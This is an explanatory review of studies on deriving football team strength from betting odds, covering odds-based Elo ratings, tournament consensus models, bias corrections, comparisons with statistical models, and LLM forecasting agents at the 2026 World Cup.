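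Wunderlich and Memmert tested the rating on 14,931 matches from 2007/08 to 2016/17. All but 473 came from the top divisions of England, Germany, Spain and Italy, and the rest were Champions League and Europa League matches between clubs from those leagues. They used the first two seasons only to move the ratings away from their common starting value, and the next three to fit an ordered logistic regression, which converts a rating gap into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. They scored the forecasts on the last five seasons, and did the same for two ordinary Elo ratings, one that used results and one that also used goal difference.

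| Source of the forecast | Log-loss (base 2) | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the match itself | 1.380 | 38.4% |
| Elo fed with earlier odds | 1.391 | 38.1% |
| Elo fed with earlier goals | 1.401 | 37.9% |
| Elo fed with earlier results | 1.403 | 37.8% |

Each forecast was significantly better than the one below it. The odds-based rating falls halfway between the results-based rating and the odds on the match itself. Wunderlich and Memmert conclude that the odds before a match contain more information about the teams than its result does. This conclusion is reasonable for Elo ratings, which reduce each match to one number, but a more detailed record of the match might compare better with the odds. They suggest adding expected goals, which value each shot by its chance of going in.

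They chose k by trying several values on the results, which can make a model look better than it is. The choice made little difference here, since the odds-based rating was still significantly better than the goals-based one at k = 30 and at k = 400.

The rating cannot match the odds on the day because it leaves out injuries, line-ups and motivation. It also leaves out the latest result, which affects the odds on the next match but not the odds used to calculate the rating.

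### How quickly the rating forgets

The best value of k was 175 for the odds-based rating and only 14 for the results-based one. Results contain a lot of luck, so a results-based rating has to move slowly. In an even match, an error of one Elo point changes the expected result by 0.00144. With k = 175, each match therefore removes about 25% of the error in a team's rating, and two or three matches remove half of it. With k = 14, each match removes 2%, and halving the error takes about 34 matches, nearly a whole season.

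Even at that slow pace, luck moves the results-based rating. A single result typically differs from its expected value by about 0.42, equivalent to about 290 Elo points. If a team's strength never changed, its rating would still fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 29 points.

Odds aren't affected by this luck, but they still react to one-off news. If a club rests its best players and its expected result falls by 0.05, the odds-based rating drops by about 9 points. After five ordinary matches, the rating has regained all but about 2 of those points. A researcher who wants to measure a club's usual strength can average the rating over a season or choose a smaller k. At k = 50, the log-loss is 1.394, which is still better than that of the goals-based rating.

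### Dortmund and Leicester

Borussia Dortmund finished second in Germany in 2013/14, and at the end of that season their odds-based and results-based ratings were almost equal. By February 2015, Dortmund were last in the table. Their results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, while their odds-based rating had hardly moved for much of that time. Dortmund then recovered and finished second and third in the next two seasons. Wunderlich and Memmert suggest that the recovery may confirm the market's judgement.

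Dortmund's recovery shows that the slump was temporary, but not that the odds were right while it lasted. At k = 14, a fall of 100 points means that Dortmund's results were worth about seven wins fewer than expected. Over roughly 20 matches, luck produces a standard deviation of less than two wins, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation, even for a case picked from hundreds of club seasons. Dortmund were probably weaker that autumn than the odds implied.

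Leicester City won promotion to the Premier League in 2014 and finished 14th. Its odds-based rating was higher than its results-based one throughout that season, by roughly 50 points at the end. When Leicester won the title in 2015/16, the results-based rating rose by about 130 points and the odds-based one by about 60. Leicester came 12th the following year, which Wunderlich and Memmert consider closer to the market's cautious estimate.

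By these figures, though, the results-based rating finished the title season only about 20 points above the odds-based one. That gap is too small for Leicester's 12th place the next season to show which rating was more accurate. The earlier gap is more interesting, because the odds rated Leicester well above its results a year before anyone expected it to win the title.

Wunderlich and Memmert say that the two cases prove nothing. They chose unusual situations to illustrate the method and did not examine other influences, such as the Dortmund coach's announcement that he would leave or the psychological effects of Leicester's success.

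Their comparison for a whole league covers Spain in 2013/14. Atlético Madrid won the title, but its average odds-based rating of 1,174 was third, behind Barcelona (1,295) and Real Madrid (1,229). Levante finished tenth with the lowest rating, 915, and Betis finished last with the 11th highest. Luck affects the league table and market errors affect the ratings, so comparing the two does not show which measured team strength more accurately.

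### Strengths from tournament odds

Before a tournament, bookmakers quote odds on every team to win it. A team's chance of winning depends on its strength and its opponents, so a weak group can make a team look better than it is. *Forecasting sports tournaments by ratings of (prob)abilities* (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik, 2010) introduced the bookmaker consensus model, which separates a team's strength from the effect of its opponents.

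The method first removes the margin. Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik (2016), in *Predictive Bookmaker Consensus Model for the UEFA Euro 2016*, assume that each bookmaker pays out the same share δ of the fair profit on every team. At decimal odds D, the chance of the title is then

p = δ / (δ + D − 1),

with δ chosen so that the chances sum to 1. This is the rule that divides r/(1 − r) by the same number for every outcome, where r is the inverse odds. Across 19 bookmakers, the median of 1 − δ was 15.1%. With that value, French odds of 4.33 become a 20.3% chance, 12% below the inverse odds. Albanian odds of 501 become 0.17%, which is 15% below. The rule thus makes a small correction for the favourite-longshot bias.

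The next step averages the bookmakers' estimates on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the last one searches for the strengths. Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024*, describe the search:

1. Give every team a provisional strength.
2. Simulate the tournament 100,000 times and count how often each team wins it.
3. Compare these shares with the bookmakers' probabilities, again as log-odds.
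4. Raise the strength of teams that win too seldom, lower the others, and simulate again.
5. Stop when the typical difference is below 0.05.

In the 2016 version, a team of strength s_A beats a team of strength s_B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). This is the Bradley–Terry model. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) gives the conversion to Elo points as R = 400 log₁₀ s, so a difference of 0.1 in the natural logarithm of strength is about 17 Elo points.

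Two mid-ranking teams show the effect of the draw. Switzerland had a 1.4% chance of winning Euro 2016 and Turkey 1.1%, but the search rated Turkey about 12 Elo points stronger. Turkey faced Spain and Croatia in its group. Switzerland's group contained France, but also Romania and Albania, two of the weakest teams in the tournament.

The model has no term for home advantage, so ratings of hosts need more care. France, the host, was rated 3 points above Germany. Subtracting the 80 points that Wunderlich and Memmert allow for home advantage in club football would leave France level with England, the fourth-ranked team. The right figure for a tournament host may be quite different, but France's rating for matches on neutral ground should certainly be lower.

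Errors in an outsider's title odds have a smaller effect on its rating, because winning the title takes several victories and the error is spread over those matches. France and Albania differ by 4.84 in the log-odds of winning the title but by only 1.72 in log strength. At that ratio, doubling an outsider's title chance raises its rating by only about 40 Elo points.

The 2024 version simulates goals instead of wins. A team with log-strength r_i scores an average of exp(0.15 + r_i − r_j) goals against a team with log-strength r_j. For the previous Euro, the log-strengths derived from the odds were 0.334 for France and −0.202 for Hungary. These give averages of 1.99 goals for France and 0.68 for Hungary in their match, which ended 1–1.

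Zeileis and his colleagues no longer forecast from the odds alone. Their forecast for the 2026 World Cup, described in *Football meets machine learning* (Zeileis, 2026), uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It combines team strengths estimated from 24 bookmakers' odds with past results, player ratings, market values and other data. In the 2024 study, the odds-based strength and the squad's market value were the most useful variables.

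The model gave Spain a 14.5% chance of the title, England and France 12.4% each, and Germany 11.2%. Many bookmakers ranked Germany seventh. They typically placed Argentina and Brazil higher than the model did; the University of Innsbruck lists those two teams at 8.2% and 4.7%. Spain won, as Il Foglio's *It wasn’t magic, it was method* (2026) records. The win is weak evidence for the model, since a rival forecast that gave Spain 12% would have done nearly as well.

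### Scoring rates from odds on results and goals

Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings give each team one number. Two matches with the same rating gap can differ in how many goals to expect, and so in the chance of a draw. Some researchers therefore estimate two numbers per match, the average number of goals each team would score if the match were repeated many times.

*Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* derives these scoring rates from 1X2 odds. It assumes that the two teams' goals follow independent Poisson distributions and looks for rates that satisfy two equations. One equation matches the model's chance of a home win or a draw to the odds, and the other does the same for an away win. These two chances always sum to 1, so the second equation repeats the first, and the equations cannot determine both rates.

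The table shows three pairs of rates that all give the away team a chance of just under 14%, about the same as in the example match.

| Home goals | Away goals | Total | Home win | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.44 | 1.64 | 55.3% | 31.1% |
| 1.76 | 0.67 | 2.43 | 63.6% | 22.7% |
| 2.40 | 0.98 | 3.38 | 68.8% | 17.6% |

Only the middle row also fits the draw odds. In a strict Poisson model, a separate equation for the draw would therefore determine the expected total of goals, because low-scoring matches are drawn more often. But that total is sensitive to small changes in the draw odds. If the chance of a draw were one percentage point higher, the implied total would fall from 2.43 goals to about 2.30. Independent Poisson distributions also do not describe draws very well, which would introduce a further error into the total, and several later models add a correction for draws.

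Odds on the number of goals are a better guide. Under the same assumptions, the chance of more than 2.5 goals depends only on the two teams' combined average, rising from 44% at 2.43 goals to 51% at 2.70.

Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, model the waiting time until each team's next goal and update the forecast during the match. They set the starting values from the last Betfair prices before kick-off for the three results and for more than 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 total goals. They choose the two scoring rates that minimise the sum of the eight squared differences between the model's probabilities and the market's. The fit is approximate because two rates cannot reproduce eight prices exactly.

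They tested the model on 280 Premier League matches from 2024/25. With rates estimated from past goals, its log-loss before kick-off was 0.999 (in natural logarithms). With rates estimated from market prices, it was 0.975, about the same as Betfair's own 0.976. A plain Poisson model fitted to the same prices scored 0.974, so the improvement came from the prices, not from the model of goal times.

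The largest change in the first round of test matches was for Leicester's visit to Manchester United, where the market prices lengthened Leicester's expected wait for a goal by 26 minutes (35%), from about 74 minutes to about 100.

These rates are specific to one match. *The Market for English Premier League (EPL) Odds* (2016) interprets them as each team's "net" scoring ability. Leicester's rate, for example, depends on United's defence as well as on Leicester's attack. To separate attack from defence, a researcher needs rates from the same clubs' matches against other opponents. A full season of a 20-club league supplies 760 scoring rates, enough to estimate 20 attacks, 20 defences and a home advantage.

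### How the favourite-longshot bias enters a rating

All of these methods start from probabilities, so any bias left in the probabilities carries over into the ratings. The next table shows how the odds for the example match are converted into ratings, once with normalised probabilities and once after a correction with the exponent of 1.12 estimated for two bookmakers.

| | Normalised | Corrected |
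|---|---|---|
| Home team's expected result | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Elo gap, home advantage included | 191 | 215 |
| Elo gap after subtracting 80 points | 111 | 135 |
| Gap in scoring rates (goals) | 1.09 | 1.24 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the error in a typical match, because the exponent is probably too large for these odds. The bias also shrinks the whole 215-point gap, including the part due to home advantage, so subtracting a fixed 80 points takes off too much and exaggerates the effect. In the return match, the same mistake has the opposite effect. Over both matches, the stronger team's lead would average about 120 points instead of 135, an understatement of about 11%.

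In the Spanish ratings for 2013/14, 379 points separate Barcelona from Levante. If the bias shrank every gap between clubs by 11%, correcting it would widen this one to about 425 points without changing the order of the clubs. But the bias is strongest in very unequal matches. Two closely matched clubs could therefore swap places if one had played many more very strong or very weak opponents, though over a full season they play almost the same ones.

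An error specific to one team can change the ranking. In the same ratings, only 18 points separate the clubs in 13th and 19th place. If the odds had overstated Getafe's chance of winning by two percentage points in every match, its rating would be about 11 points too high. Correcting the error would drop Getafe from 13th to 17th.

### Clubs that seldom meet

Ratings from different leagues can be compared only through matches between clubs from those leagues. Wunderlich and Memmert started every club at 1,000 points, and a domestic match only moves points from one club to another in the same league, so a league's average rating can change only through international matches. These made up 3% of their data. Each league had about 24 of them a season, mostly involving its best clubs.

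Suppose a league of 20 clubs is rated 50 points too low relative to other leagues. Its clubs gain about 13 points from the odds on each international match, and later domestic matches spread these points through the league. To raise the league's average by 10 points, its clubs must gain 200 points in total, which takes about 16 international matches. Under a results-based rating with k = 14, they would gain only about 1 point per match and need around 200 matches, or more than eight seasons. Odds make the adjustment much faster, but it is still slow, and a club that never plays abroad gets its share only after several rounds of domestic matches.

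Wunderlich and Memmert point out that Elo was not designed for such indirect comparisons, because a match changes only the ratings of the two teams in it. They expect better results from methods that treat all teams and matches as one network. One could, for instance, choose all the ratings at once to best fit the gaps implied by the odds for every match. The odds for a single match between Bayern Munich and Barcelona would then shift the estimates for every German and Spanish club.

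The problem is worse for national teams, which play fewer matches and rarely meet opponents from other continents outside the World Cup. Tournament odds help because bookmakers price all the teams in one market, so the consensus model places them on one scale even if they have never met.

### Testing a rating without knowing the true strengths

Because a team's true strength cannot be observed, researchers have to test a rating by the forecasts it produces. A poor forecast may come from a poor rating or from a poor conversion of ratings into probabilities, and Wunderlich and Memmert acknowledge that it is hard to tell which.

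Faulty ratings can also produce good forecasts. The regression uses match results to estimate how much weight to give each rating point. If every rating gap were 11% too small, the regression would give each point more weight, and the forecasts would hardly change. The log-loss of 1.391 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the favourite-longshot bias has compressed the ratings.

A deeper problem with the formula is that the true probabilities may not be a function of Elo ratings at all, a possibility that *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) raises. Giving each team a single number implies that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. If C's style of play troubles A, no set of ratings can reproduce the probabilities for all three matches, even when the odds are exactly right.

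Agreement with other ratings is some evidence that the consensus strengths are accurate, but does not prove it. At Euro 2016, the consensus strengths had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Elo ratings and 0.65 with the FIFA ranking, according to Zeileis and colleagues. Bookmakers can see both lists when they set their odds, so an error in the Elo ratings could reappear in the consensus.

Tournaments provide very little data for testing a forecast. Leitner and colleagues found that the consensus model forecast Euro 2008 better than the Elo and FIFA ratings did. It also picked the correct two finalists, a pairing it had given a probability of about 20.5%. But the University of Innsbruck's *Evaluation of the 2018 FIFA World Cup forecast* acknowledges that a single tournament is a poor basis for judging probabilities.

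Wunderlich and Memmert propose testing rating methods by simulation. A researcher would invent teams of known strength, generate results and check how closely each method's ratings match those strengths. For an odds-based rating, the researcher would also have to invent the odds. Such a test could measure how much a given bias distorts the ratings, but the size of the bias would still have to be estimated from real matches.

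## How odds compare with other forecasts

Despite their biases, odds have forecast football matches better than almost every public alternative in direct comparisons. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005) found that a detailed statistical model did not outperform the odds on English matches. Hvattum and Arntzen (2010) found that forecasts from Elo ratings beat several simpler methods but not the odds. More recent studies measure how much better the odds are and test whether other forecasts contain useful information that the odds leave out.

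### Ratings

In regressions on the football-data.co.uk archive, Whelan found that the two teams' Elo ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in results, while the normalised probabilities of a home win and an away win from the betting odds explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds raised the variation explained by only 0.03 percentage points.

Both shares are small because results depend so much on luck. Even the true probabilities would leave most of the variation unexplained, since nobody can know beforehand whether a team with a 50% chance will win. Elo ratings explain about three quarters as much of the variation as the odds do.

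The extra 0.03 points are negligible in practice, but chance would almost never produce a gain of that size in about 150,000 matches. The ratings may contain a little information that the odds lack. They may also correct some of the favourite-longshot bias, because normalised probabilities are least accurate in matches with a large rating gap. Whelan attributes the odds' better forecasts to information beyond past results, such as injuries and styles of play that suit one team against another, and perhaps to better models of those results.

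How well a rating predicts results also depends on its formula. In *Analysis of the predictive qualities of betting odds and FIFA World Ranking*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2016) studied the World Cups of 2006, 2010 and 2014 and found that the official ranking's forecasts improved relative to the odds after FIFA changed the formula in 2006.

Pre-match odds compare well even with evidence from the match itself. Clegg and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Klemp and others, which forecast second-half results and found that first-half goals added no significant predictive information beyond the odds. Wunderlich's doctoral thesis, *Sports forecasting* (2022), reports that odds also help predict who wins a penalty shootout.

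### Statistical models

A model that forecasts slightly worse than the odds could still be useful if it contained information that they lack. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tests this on 7,220 matches from 19 seasons of Italy's Serie A. The main model, which follows Dixon and Coles (1997), gives each club an attack rating and a defence rating, allows for home advantage, and treats goals as Poisson counts with a correction for low scores. Each forecast uses only earlier matches, and a match's weight halves every 347 days. The market's forecast comes from Pinnacle's closing odds where the archive has them, converted to probabilities by Shin's method.

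Pitcan then mixed the two forecasts. If m_i is the market's probability of outcome i and s_i is the model's, the combined probability is proportional to

m_i^(1 − w) × s_i^w,

where w is the weight on the model, from 0 to 1. Suppose the market gives 63.6%, 22.7% and 13.6% in the example match and a model gives 55%, 25% and 20%. A weight of 0.5 then puts the home team's chance at 59.5%. If the model contains useful information that the odds lack, some weight above 0 should improve the forecasts.

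Pitcan gave the model a weight of 0 because that produced the best log-loss on 2,280 matches from 2013/14 to 2018/19. A search on the 2,660 matches of the next seven seasons would have given the same weight. In both periods, the forecasts got worse as the model's weight increased.

The next table gives the scores for the later period. Log-loss uses natural logarithms. The ranked probability score (RPS), for which lower is also better, treats a draw as lying between a home win and an away win:

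RPS = ½ × [(p_H − a_H)² + (p_A − a_A)²],

where p_H and p_A are the probabilities of a home and an away win, and a_H and a_A are 1 if that result happened and 0 if not. The example match scores 0.08 after a home win, 0.21 after a draw and 0.58 after an away win.

| Forecast | RPS | Log-loss | Results right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 0.1905 | 0.962 | 54.8% |
| Model based on goals | 0.1972 | 0.986 | 53.4% |
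| Model based on shots on target | 0.2001 | 0.996 | 52.9% |
| The league's past shares of each result | 0.2318 | 1.085 | 40.6% |

The odds had a better ranked probability score (RPS) than the goals model in all seven seasons, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0046 to 0.0088 for the average difference. But the goals model achieved about four fifths of the odds' improvement in log-loss over a forecast that uses only the league's past shares of each result.

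Because goals are rare, they are a noisy record of how well a team played. Pitcan therefore fitted the same model to shots on target. The shots model forecast slightly worse on its own, but it contained information that goals did not, since the best mixture of the two models put 35% of the weight on shots. In a mixture with the odds, the shots model also received a weight of 0.

A model with a weight of 0 may still contain information that the odds lack. If it added as little as Elo ratings did in Whelan's regression, 2,280 matches would be far too few to detect it. Closing odds also reflect line-ups and injuries, which neither model uses, so part of their lead comes from late news rather than better judgement of the teams. Pitcan expects any remaining advantage over the market to come from private information, such as a club's training data.

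The study also warns against a common research design, in which researchers give a model the odds as inputs and then credit it for forecasting almost as well as the odds do. Such a model could match the odds by copying them, so if it does worse, it has lost some of the information in them. Pitcan made this mistake in a 2018 study. Its models used Bet365's odds and predicted 53.0% of results correctly, compared with 55.3% for the betting markets. Pitcan compared the 53.0% with random guessing, which gets 33% right, although predicting a home win every time would have scored about 44%.

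The gap is similar in England. In the 280 Premier League matches that Clegg and colleagues studied, their model predicted 52.9% of results correctly without market prices and Betfair predicted 56.8%, a difference of 11 matches. The log-loss gap was 0.023, close to the 0.024 in Serie A. Log-loss is the more reliable comparison because the share of correct predictions depends only on which outcome has the highest probability. When the model started from market prices, the log-loss gap closed, but the model still predicted four fewer results correctly than Betfair.

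### AI systems at the 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches. About a day before each match, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and gave probabilities for the three results. The betting market did slightly better than the best agent, with a Brier score of 0.469 against 0.471. This lead is too small to mean much, because the difference has a standard error of about 0.004 over 104 matches if an agent's probabilities typically differ from the market's by three percentage points. On log-loss, Grok (0.803) was slightly ahead of the market (0.807). The comparison used opening odds for the knockout matches, which probably understates how well the market can forecast.

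*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same tournament. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.497 when forecasting two hours before kick-off with web search, and closing odds scored 0.498. Choosing the best of seven models after the event overstates its skill, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst Brier score of the four agents in the other study. The two studies' scores are not comparable, since the market's own score differs by 0.03 between them, perhaps because they treated matches that went to extra time differently.

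An AI system with web search can look up the odds, so Pitcan's warning applies here too. The four agents' probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Claude mentioned betting odds in every forecast, but Gemini did so in only 12%. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, web search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, and explanations written with search mentioned odds 60 percentage points more often than those written without.

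Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, avoided this problem by using three small models without search tools, whose training data ended between 11 months and two years before the tournament. The models discussed 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches in groups of three and agreed on a probability for each. Their pooled forecasts did not differ significantly from Polymarket's prices. Without discussion, the same models did slightly worse, and the market was more accurate in 30 of the 44 cases. The results are surprisingly good given the models' old information, but 44 events are too few to rule out that the market is moderately more accurate.

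### Which odds forecast best

Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010) compared bookmakers with a betting exchange on 5,478 matches from three seasons in the five biggest European leagues, and found that the exchange was more accurate. Betting with bookmakers when their odds were longer than the exchange's produced better returns than average, and sometimes a profit. This suggests that the bookmaker was more often wrong when the two disagreed. Part of the exchange's greater accuracy may come from how odds are converted to probabilities, because normalisation works better for exchange prices, which have little favourite-longshot bias, than for bookmakers' odds.

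The choice of bookmaker can matter as much as when a researcher records the odds. In the 2012/13 comparison of Ladbrokes and SBOBet, the sharp firm's odds from the day before were almost as good as the soft firm's closing odds. Odds become slightly more accurate as kick-off approaches, and Whelan found a similar small gain in 3,669 American basketball games. The closing price of an exchange or a sharp bookmaker is therefore the best choice for forecasting one match, although odds from the day before may be better for measuring a team's usual strength.

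Two older studies found that odds became more accurate over time. In the study by Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, bookmakers' odds improved relative to the statistical model over five seasons, as competition between bookmakers grew. *Online bookmakers' odds as forecasts* (Štrumbelj and Robnik-Šikonja, 2010) found a similar improvement for ten online bookmakers in six European leagues.

The market's forecasts for Serie A show no clear sign of further improvement. Their RPS varied between 0.182 and 0.197 from 2019/20 to 2025/26, without a trend. A single season's average has a standard error of about 0.007, so chance can explain most of this variation.

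The odds can also score better without being better forecasts, because matches have become easier to predict. This happens when the gap between rich and poor clubs widens, and every competent forecast then improves. Wunderlich, Seck and Memmert (2021) found that luck now plays a smaller part in Premier League goals than it used to, which would have the same effect. Comparing the odds with a fixed model in each season largely avoids this problem. In Serie A the market's lead over the goals model was 0.010 in the first of the seven seasons and 0.004 in the last, but these figures are also too noisy to show a decline.

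### Betting profits and accuracy

A forecaster can profit from betting, by luck or systematically, without being more accurate than the market. *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2020) shows this using theory, simulations and data from three sports. The profits that some models and tipsters make therefore don't by themselves show that their forecasts are better than the odds.

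A model can make money against a bookmaker whose probabilities are more accurate than its own. Suppose the true chances in a match are 50% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 25% for an away win. A bookmaker puts them at 46%, 27% and 27% and, with an overround of 1.04, offers odds of 2.09 on a home win. A bettor's model puts them at 60%, 20% and 20%. The model is wrong by ten percentage points about the home team and the bookmaker by only four. Betting on the home team, as the model suggests, still has an expected payout of 0.50 × 2.09 = 1.045 per unit staked, a profit of 4.5%. To be profitable, a model only has to pick outcomes whose odds are too long, whereas accuracy scores measure how far its probabilities are from the truth in all matches, including those on which it recommends no bet.

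The World Cup agents show how weak the connection can be in a small sample.

| Agent | Brier score | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.4705 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | +3.7% |

Claude had the best Brier score of the four and was the only one to lose money. It placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, in a tournament where favourites won more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, or 10%, without any forecasting. At odds of about 1.6, the return on 104 such bets has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so this profit could easily be luck.

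The profit that Clegg and colleagues report is similarly uncertain. They simulated bets during matches, when their model got 68.5% of results right and Betfair got 69.5%. The bets made a profit of 1.0%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.8% to 5.9%. The 37,467 bets came from only 280 matches, and some of the prices may not have been available to a real customer.

*The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* offers stronger evidence that odds omit some useful information. Betting on the pooled tips of amateurs returned 1.3% over 68,339 events. If this result holds up, the tips contained information that the odds lacked, but they were not necessarily better forecasts overall. In the Serie A models, for example, shots on target improved the forecasts based on goals, even though the shots model was less accurate than the goals model.

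An accurate forecaster can also fail to make a profit. *Sports forecasting* (2009), by Spann and Skiera, compares odds, prediction markets and tipsters over three seasons of German football. Odds and prediction markets were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the tipsters. None of the forecasts earned systematic profits, because the state-owned bookmaker kept 25% of the stakes.

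A record of betting profits is a poor reason to prefer a model to the odds as a measure of team strength. It is more informative to compare how accurately the model and the odds forecast the same matches. Accuracy and profit do go together in some fields. Wunderlich cites a study in which financial analysts with accurate earnings forecasts also made more profitable share recommendations.

### How a biased forecast can be the most accurate

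A forecast can be wrong because it distorts information or because it lacks it. Suppose half the home teams in a league have a 70% chance of winning and the other half have a 30% chance. A bookmaker can tell the two groups apart, but its odds imply chances of 66% and 34%, which is a favourite-longshot bias. A rating system misplaces a fifth of each group. It gives the teams it rates as strong a 62% chance and the others 38%. Both figures are correct on average (for the teams rated as strong, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%).

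The rating system is perfectly calibrated and the bookmaker is not, but the bookmaker's home-win probability has the smaller expected squared error. The error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.04² = 0.212 for the bookmaker and 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 for the rating system. Distortion adds 0.002 to the bookmaker's error, while missing information adds 0.026 to the rating system's.

Pitcan compared closing odds with a goals model in Serie A. In a regression of home wins on the forecast probabilities, the slope was 0.995 for the goals model and 1.103 for the odds, even after Shin's correction. A slope above 1 means that the actual win rate rises faster than the forecast probability. The fitted regression implies that home teams priced at 30% won about 26% of the time, while those priced at 70% won about 70%. The slope for the odds is only about two standard errors from 1, so some of this error may be chance. The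 odds still had the better ranked probability score, log-loss and Brier score, because they separated strong teams from weak ones more clearly.

The favourite-longshot bias is also small compared with the odds' advantage over other forecasts. If the true chances in the example match are 66.6%, 21.3% and 12.1%, as the errors measured by Hegarty and Whelan suggest, normalisation worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0013. In Serie A, the goals model's Brier score was 0.0145 worse than the odds', a difference about eleven times as large.

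An error about a single club worsens the average score even less. Suppose the odds overstate one club's chance of winning by two percentage points in every match and understate the draw and the opponent's win by one point each. This adds 0.0006 to the expected Brier score of the club's matches. In a league of 20 clubs, each club plays in a tenth of the matches, so the league's average rises by 0.00006. No comparison of forecasts over a few thousand matches could detect so small a difference, although the error would shift the club's rating by about 11 Elo points.

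## Arguments for and against odds as a proxy for true strength

Betting odds predict match results well, but a good prediction can reflect many factors unrelated to a team's usual strength. Whether odds are a good measure of strength therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know about the team.

### The case for odds

Sports scientists who study tactics or fitness have to allow for team strength, because strong teams pass more, shoot more and win more whatever tactics they choose. In his 2022 thesis, Wunderlich criticises the usual measures of strength, which are final league position, points total and whether a team reached the knockout stage. These all measure success, which depends partly on the matches under study. A team that wins several matches by luck finishes higher in the table, and the researcher then treats those wins as expected of a strong team. Odds avoid this problem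 because they are available before kick-off.

In *Using the wisdom of crowds in sports*, Wunderlich (2025) compared odds with methods based on points or goals in nearly 100,000 matches from 17 seasons of 17 European men's leagues. The odds were better at predicting both the winner and each team's goals. His examples also suggest that team strength can confound the link between performance and success, because strong teams do well at both.

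Some of the odds' advantage in this test must come from news about the match rather than better knowledge of the teams. But the Elo rating calculated from past odds includes none of the day's news, and it still beat ratings calculated from results or goals.

Klemp, Wunderlich and Memmert (2021), in *In-play forecasting in football using event and positional data*, examined the confounding in 50 Bundesliga matches from 2014/15. They calculated 18 performance indicators for the first half, such as shots, passes and the share of the pitch each team controlled. For three of these indicators, the table shows how the difference between the two teams correlated with the difference in their odds-implied chances of winning and with the goal difference in each half.

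| First-half indicator | Strength (from odds) | First-half goals | Second-half goals | Second-half goals, allowing for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Passes | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Clearances | −0.15 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Teams that cleared the ball more often tended to be ahead at half-time, but this does not mean that clearances win matches, because teams that are already ahead clear the ball to protect their lead. Team strength may fully explain the link between shots and later goals. Strength had a correlation of 0.42 with shots and 0.34 with goals, so if shots and later goals were connected only through strength, their correlation would be about 0.42 × 0.34 = 0.14, close to the 0.12 that the study found.

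None of these figures is precise. The last correlation for passes, 0.19, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.44, so the study cannot show that passing is uninformative once strength is known.

Klemp and colleagues also used 31,912 matches from ten leagues to forecast the result of the second half alone, as if the score were 0–0 at half-time. They fitted their models on about half of the matches and calculated the ranked probability score (lower is better) on the rest.

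| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Past shares of each result | 0.2171 |
| Goal difference in the first half | 0.2161 |
| Odds before the match | 0.1992 |
| Odds and first-half goal difference | 0.1990 |

Adding first-half goals to the odds did not significantly improve the forecasts (p = 0.29). The paper concludes that these goals provide no information about the rest of a match beyond what is already in the odds.

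This is good evidence that goals are a noisy measure of strength, but weaker evidence that the odds are right. If the odds typically misjudged the gap between two teams by 0.3 goals per match, or about 50 Elo points, each unexpected first-half goal should raise the expected second-half goal difference by only about 0.02, because luck plays such a large part in 45 minutes of football. This test would not detect an effect that small. Teams may also defend more once they are ahead, which would hide some of what a lead reveals about their strength.

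### Strength on the day and usual strength

The odds on a match reflect the venue, injuries, line-ups, fatigue and motivation as well as the teams' usual strength. Csató and Petróczy (2025), in *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?*, give this as one reason for measuring strength with Elo ratings instead. Most of the 268 shootouts they studied in European club competitions followed the second leg of a tie. A team that won the first leg at home by two goals will still advance if it loses the second by one, so it has little reason to attack. Its odds of winning the second match lengthen even though the team is no weaker, and subtracting home advantage does not correct this.

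Csató and Petróczy found no relation between Elo ratings and success in 268 shootouts. Wunderlich's thesis, which measures strength with odds adjusted for home advantage, reports that the stronger team won 53.6% of 1,067 shootouts, mostly in national cups. The different results do not show that odds are the better measure, because a sample of 268 could easily miss an advantage of 3.6 percentage points when the standard error of the win rate is about 3 points. Csató and Petróczy also point out that teams are more evenly matched in European competitions than in national cups.

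Averaging a club's odds over many matches removes the effects of one-off circumstances only if they cancel. Injuries should roughly cancel over several seasons if all clubs suffer them equally. The effect of resting players for European matches does not cancel for the best clubs, because they play in Europe almost every year. If a club rests players in 10 of its 38 league matches and is 40 Elo points weaker on those days, its average rating for the season is about 11 points too low, and adding more seasons does not correct this. A researcher can reduce the error by leaving out league matches played close to European ones.

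For some questions, however, the measure should reflect a weakened line-up. A researcher needs to know how strong a team was on a given day to judge whether it played better than expected, but not to compare whole squads.

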